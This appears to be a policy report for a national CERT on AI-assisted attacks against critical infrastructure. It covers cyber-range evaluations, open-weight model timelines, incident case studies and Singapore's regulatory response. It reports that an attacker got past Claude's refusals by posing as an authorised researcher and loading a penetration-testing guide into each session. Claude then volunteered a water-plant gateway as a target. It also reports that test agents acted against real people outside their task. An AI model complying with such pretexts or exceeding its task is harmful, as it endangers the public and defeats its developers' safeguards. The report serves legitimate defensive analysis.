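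Sceptics also argue, according to the research group Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a catastrophe even though the model roughly matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests. That is some reassurance about the first weeks after a release, but little evidence of what the model can do in an attacker's hands, because OpenAI had put strict limits on the public version.

The trend matters to a CERT mainly for planning. If it takes 18 months to design a programme and get it to operators, the horizon would grow almost fivefold in that time at the slower rate and about fourteenfold at the faster one. At either rate, a plan based on what models could do when the work started would be badly out of date.

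### When anyone can download the same ability

In spring 2026 few people could use the strongest models without safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations and estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to match it. GPT-5.5 put that estimate in doubt within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI could still restrict its model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its users, so the release date of a comparable open-weight model matters more to a CERT.

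In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of 10 attempts.

A second test measured how far Kimi K3 could get towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it for 20 flaws on average. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

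AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It compared each open model with closed models that had performed similarly and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on cyber ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

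Open models also cost less to run. A full run on a range cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. For the price of one closed-model run, an attacker could try about 70 networks with DeepSeek.

The delay before open-weight models match closed ones has since stayed about the same, while the level of capability has risen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared a model that became downloadable in November with a closed model from June. They performed similarly on three new ranges with stronger protections. On one range, Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither finished Zero Energy. *Chinese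 open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that a successful attack with Kimi cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tasks.

If a delay of 4 to 7 months also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, an open model able to take over Zero Energy would appear between March and June 2027. It could come sooner, since the older GPT-6 Astra can also take it over. The delay may not hold, but a CERT can reasonably use spring 2027 as a deadline for work that depends on attackers not having such a model.

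### Tests aimed at industrial systems

Cooling Tower is one simulated plant, and the other ranges described here imitate company networks. There is therefore less evidence on industrial systems than on company networks, and much of it comes from tests of a single stage of an attack.

The industrial security company Frenos tested 10 models on planning. It gave each model information about possible targets, and the model had to plan the steps towards a particular objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Three others that Frenos also regarded as frontier models succeeded only 18 to 32 percent of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36 percent of attempts, and the best American one in 5 percent.

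Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check the scores or tell which products they describe. It also sells security to industrial operators, so it benefits if they are worried. But its setup was fairly simple, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said that a better one could have raised the scores. Probably the most useful finding is that models that count as frontier by general ability differ greatly in their knowledge of industrial systems, so a CERT can't infer that knowledge from general ability.

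Planning an attack is also much easier than achieving its physical effect. Zhou and colleagues tested agents on real controllers, and the agents sustained the intended effect in only 31 percent of attempts. Frenos used different models and tasks, so the gap between its 90 percent and this 31 percent is only a rough guide to the difference in difficulty.

Other tests look at how much a model helps a person. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described a report in which Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against PLCs of the kind that water utilities use. Such tests may be closer to the near-term danger than tests of a model working alone, because a person can correct the model when it misunderstands the plant. For the same reason, a model that fails to finish Cooling Tower by itself could still be useful to an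 attacker.

Low success rates can also understate the risk to operators. Sabin points out that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial equipment, so even a failed attack may interrupt service. An attempt that scores zero on a cyber range could stop a pump in a real treatment plant.

### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can often try again, so even a 30 percent success rate per attempt can make eventual success likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3, the success rate on Cooling Tower in May, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent.

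That figure is imprecise because it rests on only ten attempts. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 7 to 65 percent, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from about 30 percent to more than 99 percent. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are compatible with a true rate as low as 74 percent.

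The attempts may not be independent either. A model that lacks a particular skill will probably fail at the same point each time, so five attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. Starting again helps much more when the model failed because it happened to follow a bad lead.

To account for defenders, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p. After each failure, defenders detect the attacker and remove them for good with probability d; otherwise the attacker tries again. The attacker is therefore back where they started with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and their overall chance of success is p / (p + (1 − p)d). With p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, this is 0.3 / 0.65, or 46 percent.

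The table applies both formulas to three results on AISI's ranges.

| Model and range | Full successes | 95% interval for the true rate | At least one success in five attempts | Success if defenders evict after half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 41% | 18% |
| Mythos Preview (May), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 83% | 46% |
| Mythos Preview (May), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 99% | 75% |

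Better detection brings diminishing returns in this model. With p = 0.3, raising d from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the attacker's chance from 81 to 46 percent, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 only cuts the chance to 30 percent. The attacker's chance can never fall below p, because defenders who act only after a failure always let the first attempt finish. To lower it further, they have to interrupt attempts under way or remove weaknesses from the network so that each attempt is less likely to work. Evicting the attacker after a failure makes little difference against an AI model that succeeds nearly every time, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

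### What a CERT can infer without live defenders

The ranges have no defenders, so they resemble a small utility more than a bank. CISA tested two critical infrastructure organisations with a human team of attackers and published the results in August. One organisation provided government services and the other ran water and wastewater systems. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reported that only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. At the other organisation, the real alarms were lost among false ones, and nobody responded. An AI agent attacking an operator like that would have much the same freedom as it has on a range.

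A CERT can therefore apply AISI's results fairly directly to operators with weak protection and no one monitoring their networks. It should assume that an attacker who gets into such an operator's office network can take control of it with a downloaded model, for the price of running a few attempts. It should not assume the same about lasting physical damage, because the evidence for that comes from one undefended cyber range and a set of laboratory processes.

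For operators with working security teams, the test scores could overstate or understate the threat. Staff who investigate alerts would stop some attacks that succeeded on the ranges. But the models AISI tested worked alone and within a fixed budget, and Zorz notes that better supporting software, more money or a human guide could have improved their results. So a CERT can't simply lower the scores to allow for defenders. It also shouldn't treat a failed test as proof that an attack is impossible, since Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved in a few weeks.

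GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, and its fastest took over five. In CISA's exercise, the better security team disconnected infected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). A team that fast would have many chances to interrupt an attack that long, provided the model did something that raised an alert.

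However, a fast response at the first machine was not enough to stop CISA's attackers, who eventually took over the Windows network at both organisations and reached the systems that each considered most sensitive. After disconnecting one machine, defenders still have to find out where else the intruder has been.

A CERT that wants better evidence can add defenders to its own ranges, but it has to contain the agents it tests. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk tests and resumed most of them around 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*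 (2026). A national team with less experience should start with a range that has no internet connection.

It can also measure an operator's defences without using AI, by running an exercise with human attackers. The exercise shows whether anyone notices the intrusion, how long they take to disconnect the first compromised machine and whether they find the others. The results give a rough value for d at that operator, which testing a model cannot provide. The exercise should include a night or a weekend, because an AI agent can keep working after the security staff go home.

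## What attackers have already done with AI

Attackers have used AI models to break into government networks, steal data and write tools aimed at industrial controllers. There is still no public proof that an attack using AI has interrupted an essential service. The most disruptive attacks of 2026 hit American water systems in July and French supermarket refrigeration in October. Both exploited controllers exposed to the internet, and investigators have not established whether the attackers used AI.

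### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group chose the targets and built the system that ran the model. The model searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while people stepped in at about four to six decision points in each intrusion. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords the model reported did not work.

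Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service. It published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could search for. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed the account for that reason. Anthropic had the best view of what happened because it could read the attackers' prompts, but outsiders could not check its account.

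Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical work. A high share shows automation but is little evidence of judgment, because an ordinary network scanner also carries out thousands of steps after a single command. The small number of human decisions is better evidence, since the model must have chosen many of the steps in between. However, humans still made the most important decisions, such as whom to attack. The campaign therefore shows that a state group could hand most of the routine work to a model, but it is weak evidence that the model could have run the campaign alone.

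### The Monterrey water utility

A Mexican case from the following months is much better documented. In late February 2026, the security company Gambit Security recovered files from servers that an attacker had been using against Mexican government bodies since December. Check Point Research reported that the files covered 34 sessions, in which the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts and AI carried out 5,317 commands. That is about five commands for each prompt, so a person was directing the work fairly closely.

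The victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Claude at first refused requests it recognised as attacks. The attacker then presented the work as authorised security research and stored a guide to penetration testing where each new session would load it, SC Media reported, and Claude complied from then on.

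Gambit asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility, which handles water and drainage for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos analysed more than 350 recovered artifacts, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. The attacker got into the office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for stealing passwords, searching databases and moving between machines, and kept revising it as parts failed. It also turned a basic program for controlling compromised computers into a dependable one within two days. All of this used publicly known techniques. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish.

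During this search Claude found a server that passes data between the plant's control system and the office network. Although the attacker had not asked it to look for industrial equipment, Claude recognised what the server was, classed it as a high-value target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

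A single password protected the login page. Claude studied the supplier's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and guesses specific to the utility, and ran two rounds of automated attempts. Every attempt failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached a control system or could see how the plant was running. The software on that server can be used to control the plant as well as monitor it, so a correct guess might have let someone with no industrial training interfere with operations. They would still have had to work out what each setting did.

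The harm to the other victims is disputed. According to SC Media, Gambit found that the attacker stole nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter lists and civil registry files. The tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports Gambit's description of how the attacker used Claude but does not establish how much data was stolen. Investigators have not identified the attacker, and Gambit did not think a foreign government was involved.

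Gambit has since found that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code in intrusions into six organisations in late June, including an Australian energy utility, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were preparing to interfere with Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers (PLCs), including safety controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, advisory AA26-231A). The attackers concentrated on critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. They used internet scanning services to find controllers that were exposed and poorly protected. They then used AI to write scripts for breaking into the controllers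 or stopping them from working, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

The agencies reported no disruption. They judged that the activity was "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance", in which the attackers tested their tools on particular controller models and learned about the sites for later use. But the attackers wrote data to controllers as well as reading data from them. Writing to a controller that is running a real process can affect that process, even if the attacker only means to run a test. The agencies did not name the victims or attackers, or say how many controllers were involved.

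The agencies also published little that would let anyone check the label "AI-generated". The advisory doesn't include the attackers' prompts, account records from an AI developer or an annotated copy of a script, any of which would help, and it doesn't name a model. Several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and NSA, which had not answered when *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) was published.

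The agencies may have intelligence they cannot release. They may also have inferred from the code's style that AI was used, as investigators have done elsewhere. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes one group whose malicious modules had characteristics "typical of LLM generation", and another that Check Point thought had "likely" used AI. Style is weak evidence, because a tidy programmer can write code that looks like a model's, and an attacker can remove the signs of AI before using the code.

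Even if AI wrote the scripts, the attackers may not have needed it. The scripts relied on a free software library that already handles communication with S7 controllers, so a competent programmer could have written something similar. Whether the attackers needed AI makes little difference to a utility, which has to get its controllers off the internet either way. It matters more to a national CERT trying to forecast the number of attackers, because a group that depends on AI for its scripts could not have tried this a few years ago.

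### The July attacks on US water systems

Three weeks before that advisory, attackers had disrupted water utilities in at least 12 states. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, hitting PLCs and the screens that staff use to monitor them. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. In Clayton County, Georgia, officials told residents to boil their water and restored service within a few hours, after tests showed the water was safe. In New Jersey, two attacks on internet-exposed devices stopped staff from monitoring or managing them remotely. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water supply.

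Cybersecurity Dive mentioned no use of AI in these attacks. People have connected them to AI mainly because of the equipment. Attackers had added Siemens S7-1200 controllers to their targets in the months before August, and AA26-231A covers the same series. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) discussed the water attacks and the AI-written scripts together, and noted that the device in the advisory had played a key role in the attacks. The same people were plausibly behind both, but this does not show that anyone used an AI-written script in July. The attackers would not have needed one to reach a controller that a utility had left open to the internet.

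US authorities suspect groups linked to Iran. This is unconfirmed, but the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that the attackers used AI. Iranian-affiliated attackers had been disrupting the same kinds of controller since at least March. Minnesota officials said it was unclear whether a single actor had carried out all the attacks there. A group called APT Iran claimed credit in August and said it had worked with CyberAv3ngers, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard backs. APT Iran also claimed to have access to power grids and telecoms systems. Groups like this gain from exaggerating their reach, so the claim adds little evidence. A CERT can reasonably treat Iran as the leading suspect when deciding which utilities to warn, but it should not tell them that Iran's responsibility is established.

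Around the same time, a British power plant reportedly shut down for four days after Iran-backed hackers broke in. Sabin cited a Telegraph report that the wider power supply was unaffected. The public does not know what kind of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached, and nothing published so far shows that AI was involved.

### Attacks since September 2026

In the most destructive attack of the autumn, on 11 and 12 October, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 supermarkets in France. This caused fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). On 9 November, France formally attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command. No government has made a similar attribution for the July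 attacks in the United States.

It is not clear whether AI helped the attackers. An Israeli incident responder told NPR that it appeared to have helped Iranian hackers learn quickly how to manipulate refrigeration equipment. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the industrial security company Claroty then used AI to repeat six months of its own manual research on equipment of the kind the attackers hit, which took 28 minutes and cost about $6. The experiment shows how much work AI could have saved the attackers, but the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, which has tracked CyberAv3ngers for about nine months, has not been able to determine whether they used it.

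Recorded Future did find that the group has changed how it uses AI. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that the group had used to look up default PLC passwords and draft scripts. Two years later, servers that the group probably uses held software for accessing several AI models through one interface, along with chat applications for Persian speakers. Other servers in its network communicated with infrastructure that hosts Claude, although Recorded Future has not confirmed any misuse. If the group now spreads its work over several models, a ban by one developer will disrupt it much less than the 2024 ban did. Between August and October the group also probed firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries, targeting a type that often protects industrial networks.

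The evidence is more direct for ARTEX, one of the agentic offensive frameworks that CISA warned about. Its developer released it for free in July. Since August, attackers have used it to target sectors including energy, health care and telecoms, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of target to privileged access.

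The harm the FBI described was to data. Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised customers of a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected organisations. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

US agencies have since reported more attacks of this kind while giving few details. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes largely automated campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI. The FBI named no victims. CISA reported numerous incidents in November but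 would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected (*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Neither agency has said whether any operator lost service.

### How much AI has mattered so far

The cases with the best evidence that attackers used AI mostly involve stolen data. There is little or no public evidence that they used it in the cases that caused the most physical harm.

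| Case | What AI did | Harm known to the public | Evidence of AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Most of the routine intrusion work | Break-ins at a few organisations | Anthropic's monitoring of its own service |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | Wrote tools, found the gateway, guessed passwords | Compromised office network; no known effect on the plant | Prompts and scripts from the attacker's servers |
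| US water systems, July 2026 | Unknown | Lost pressure, flooding, a boil-water notice | None |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Wrote attack scripts | None reported | The agencies' statement |
| ARTEX, since August 2026 | Ran several stages of each intrusion | Stolen personal data | FBI investigations and exposed attacker servers |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Unknown | Fires, damaged equipment, spoiled food | One incident responder's impression |

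Dragos concluded from its investigations that current models do not give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems. It had also seen no attacker use an autonomous agent to disrupt infrastructure. The five agencies used stronger language in August, writing that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed for functional attack tools.

These judgments conflict less than they seem to because they concern different attackers. Dragos asked whether AI can do anything that an experienced attacker could not, while the agencies described what it does for less experienced ones. Dragos largely agrees with the agencies about the second group, because Claude supplied the industrial knowledge that the Monterrey intruder lacked.

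The harder disagreement is about what has held attackers back. According to Help Net Security's account of Kaspersky's research, they have lacked industrial know-how. If that is right, easy access to that know-how should soon lead to many more attacks. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics has done more than AI to increase attacks on industrial systems, because Iran's hackers have "taken the gloves off".

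For sabotage, the record so far fits Tufts's explanation better. CyberAv3ngers was already attacking American water controllers in 2023. Attacks on US water and energy systems increased after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and the people most likely to be responsible had studied such equipment for years. The one attacker known to have relied on a model for industrial knowledge could not get past a password prompt. AI has made a clearer difference in data theft. One person using models from two companies compromised at least nine Mexican government agencies in about two months, which would once have been a lot of work for a team.

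Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would profit from alarm, so its restrained judgment deserves some weight. Its evidence from Monterrey, though, dates from January, before any model had completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. The judgment fairly describes what attackers had done by then, but it is a poor basis for planning for what they will do in 2027.

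### Why the public record is unreliable

Every AI-run operation in Check Point Research's spring review came to light because the attacker made a mistake or an AI company noticed the activity. No victim's own defences identified one. A model's commands look much like a skilled person's, so a victim may record an AI-run intrusion as an ordinary one. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private server and left no files exposed, there may be no evidence to correct that record.

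The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. Claude appears in many of them, partly because Anthropic monitors its service and publishes some of what it finds. On the ARTEX servers that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common, mainly cheap ones from DeepSeek. A CERT that learned about the threat only from American developers' reports would misjudge which models attackers use.

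Other cases stay hidden because agencies withhold victims' names and embarrassed victims sometimes deny that anything happened. Sources disagree even on the size of the Mexican campaign. Check Point Research counted nine government agencies, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations as well as the water utility.

The same promotional material also makes the case sound worse than it was. It advertises "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", but Dragos found only a failed attempt to log in to a gateway. Another vendor, Anomali (2026), listed CyberAv3ngers as the actor behind the activity in AA26-231A, although the agencies had not attributed it to anyone. A reader of both pages might believe that Iran had used AI to break into a water plant's controls, which neither investigation found.

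Recorded Future found 1,506 servers running the attack software ARTEX on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. The doubling is good evidence that more people are trying the tool, but it does not mean that twice as many organisations were attacked. IntelFusions notes that these are servers and not confirmed attacks. Some may belong to authorised testers, and only about one in six stayed online for the whole 30 days.

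Coincidence can also mislead people. The FBI published its first ARTEX alert during a week of failures at Microsoft 365, the US air traffic system and several banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that officials had linked none of the failures to ARTEX, and that several had ordinary technical causes.

A national CERT can avoid adding to the confusion by recording AI use in each incident as confirmed, suspected or unknown, along with the reason. Prompts recovered from an attacker's server would justify "confirmed". The style of a script would justify only "suspected", as would the word "artex" in network traffic, since attackers can change such labels. The CERT would record the July water attacks as "unknown", because the evidence doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

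## Warning operators and making them act

When a new AI model raises the threat, a national CERT can publish an advisory, brief selected operators in private, write to their boards, order them to act or have the rules changed. Singapore used most of these methods in 2026. Its warnings came out within weeks but were not binding, and most duties in its new code of practice start only in July 2027. The most disruptive attacks of 2026 came through industrial controllers exposed to the internet, but Singapore's first advisory listed removing unnecessary internet-facing services only among its longer-term steps.

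### Five ways to reach an operator

The times in this table are rough estimates, apart from those for Singapore.

| Method | Time needed | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Days | A threat to many operators, including some the CERT does not know | Nobody has to read it |
| Private briefing | Hours or days, once a secure channel exists | Sensitive details of a current attack | Leaves out operators without vetted staff |
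| Letter to boards | Weeks (Singapore's came 20 days after its advisory) | Decisions about money and risk | Starts a review, which may fix nothing |
| Binding order | Days, if the law already gives the power | One urgent step that is the same for everyone | A mistaken order can interrupt a service |
| Change in the rules | Months or years (Singapore's came 105 days after its advisory, with another year for most duties) | Precautions that must continue after the alarm fades | Often too late for the threat that prompted it |

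The choice depends mostly on what the CERT knows. If it has only a worrying test result, it can justify an advisory and a letter, but it could hardly say what an order should require. If attackers are already tampering with a particular controller, the CERT should phone the owners and, where the law allows, order them to disconnect it.

A CERT needs to vet people and set up a channel before an emergency if it wants to brief operators privately. Otherwise it will probably have to rely on a public advisory. After an espionage group called UNC3886 attacked infrastructure in Singapore, the government said in 2025 that it would share classified threat intelligence with owners of critical infrastructure (The Star, *Singapore gov't to share classified threat intelligence with critical sectors*, 2025).

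### Singapore from April to October 2026

On 15 April the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its advisory on frontier AI, with six immediate measures and 12 longer-term ones. CSA said it had no indication that anyone was misusing the new capabilities. The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that the advisory was not binding but signalled what CSA expected, and that they should document the steps they took. An advisory can therefore have some influence on companies that get legal advice.

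CSA's chief executive, David Koh, wrote to the boards and chief executives of all CII owners on 5 May. He asked each board to commission a review of cyber risks in both IT and OT, and to check whether patching and incident response were fast enough. Boards had to respond to any serious gap with a repair plan or an "explicit risk acceptance" decision, according to Computer Weekly's *CSA*. CSA would follow up through each sector's lead agency in the coming weeks. This made the letter stronger than the advisory, because a director who signs a decision to accept a risk cannot later claim to have been unaware of it.

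The same day, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament that the government had no access to Claude Mythos and judged the risk from published tests, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI developers (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026). Other small states are likely to be in the same position, and Singapore's example suggests that they don't need to wait for access before warning operators.

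Tan described the new models as "part of a continuum rather than a step change", while Koh's letter said that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" within a month. Both statements can be true, because steady progress can still make a patching schedule too slow. But a board that read both on the same day could reasonably have wondered how urgent the matter was.

Four days later the national security minister, K. Shanmugam, named telecoms as a sector at particular risk. *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences* (Sun, 2026) reported that the telecoms regulator had sent companies its own advisory on updating their risk models and continuity plans. A sector regulator can give more specific advice than a national agency because the companies it oversees run similar equipment.

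Ministers announced a revised code of practice on 22 July. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA)'s *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (2026) gave its release date as later in the year, but CSA issued the code on 29 July. That is fast for a binding rule. The US rule on incident reporting was still unfinished after more than three years. But Singapore had a head start because it was revising an existing code and had announced one of the main new requirements in March, before the April advisory.

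The government's public assessment of the threat did not keep up with reported attacks. In an answer on 5 May, Tan said that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run a whole campaign. In August a member of Parliament asked about reports that OpenAI models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously, and MDDI replied that Tan's answer had already addressed the matter. In October Shanmugam announced a new national strategy that includes using the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026).

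### What the Singapore code requires

The old code required only one board member to understand cyber risks. The new one makes the whole board accountable, according to Lee (2026), in *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyberthreats*. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026) sets out the duties in detail:

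- The board must state how much cyber risk it accepts, oversee the security budget and insurance, and set the longest outage it can tolerate. It has to review all of this at least once a year and record the review in its minutes.
- Directors need training every year and a briefing on current threats every six months.
- Senior management must put in writing who has authority to report incidents, investigate them and decide on trade-offs in risk.
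- The company must hold the highest tier of Singapore's Cyber Trust Mark, which Lee says covers 22 areas of security. Existing owners have until 31 December 2027.
- Owners must run an exercise every year that includes systems connected to the CII. The first can be as late as July 2028.

The code also extends technical controls to systems that connect to CII but are not designated as CII. Owners must list these systems, separate them into network segments, close unused ports, require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for privileged accounts, and report suspicious activity to CSA. These controls close a gap in the 2022 code, since intruders had been reaching CII through these less closely watched systems.

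Two of the changes are weaker than press reports made them sound. The duties that Stephenson Harwood lists concern oversight, and none makes a manager personally liable when an attack succeeds, though the title of GovInsider's *Singapore to hold senior management of CIIs responsible for future breaches* (2026) suggests such liability. Under the code, an owner must help CSA install an intrusion detection system if the Commissioner asks, whereas Lee reported that operators would have to use one built by a Ministry of Defence centre.

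Most of the new duties take effect on 29 July 2027. An open-weight model able to take over AISI's hardest test network may well appear before then. CSA would have to use its other powers to deal with an urgent weakness in the meantime, and Tan reminded Parliament in May that CSA can direct CII owners to act.

### Advice from Canada, Britain, the Five Eyes and India

In June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) told business leaders that frontier AI would transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They asked them to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten access and prepare for incidents, and acknowledged that these actions were not new.

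Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) recommended eight actions, adding central logging and clear rules for staff who use AI tools. Canada takes part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but its public advice is much like Singapore's. Access to a model may help an agency more in finding flaws than in deciding what to tell operators. Canada's earlier guidance does go further on one point, telling critical infrastructure operators to prepare for long periods cut off from outside networks.

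In an open letter, the British government told businesses to take the same steps against AI cyber threats as against ordinary cyberattacks, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The letter said boards should follow the government's governance code, obtain its basic security certificate and use the NCSC's free advice and warning service. A small company can remember these three steps, but they include no guidance for a waterworks on its controllers. New Zealand's NCSC's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* lists questions for leaders to put to their security teams, such as whether their programme for managing vulnerabilities needs to change. Questions suit a board better than a technical checklist, provided that someone in the company can answer them.

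India's CERT-In has stronger legal powers than most computer emergency response teams. It can issue binding directions, and since 2022 it has required organisations to report incidents within six hours, as JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) explains. On frontier AI, it has so far chosen guidance over binding directions, publishing a high-severity advisory on 26 April and a 38-page blueprint on 25 May. In *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), the law firm Khaitan & Co already regards the advisory as a baseline against which others may judge a company's readiness.

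CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) is unusual in setting deadlines. It divides the work into the first week, the rest of the first month and the second month, and gives operators 12 hours, where feasible, to deal with flaws that attackers are already exploiting on internet-facing or vital systems. An auditor can check whether an operator met a deadline like that, but not whether it acted "swiftly", the Five Eyes agencies' word.

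### Writing a warning that an operator can use

The August US advisory on Siemens controllers, AA26-231A, is much more specific than Singapore's April advisory. CSA was preparing every kind of organisation for a possible threat, while the US agencies were describing one already under way, but the comparison still shows what an operator needs.

| What the operator needs to know | Singapore, 15 April | AA26-231A, 19 August |
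|---|---|---|
| Does this concern me? | Addressed to organisations in general | Lists five series of Siemens controllers and the six sectors most targeted |
| What is happening? | Models may cut the time to build an exploit from months to hours; no sign of misuse | Attackers are finding exposed controllers and reading and writing their data |
| What should I do? | Six immediate measures, none specific to industrial equipment | Seven numbered steps, with the settings to change |
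| By when? | "Immediate", with no date | "As soon as possible", with no date |
| Have they already got in? | Look for unusual behaviour | Look for specific signs, such as a configuration change with no matching work order |

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA also recognised that many owners rely on contractors and may not know that their controllers are exposed. They asked owners to pass the advisory on to those contractors and request the changes.

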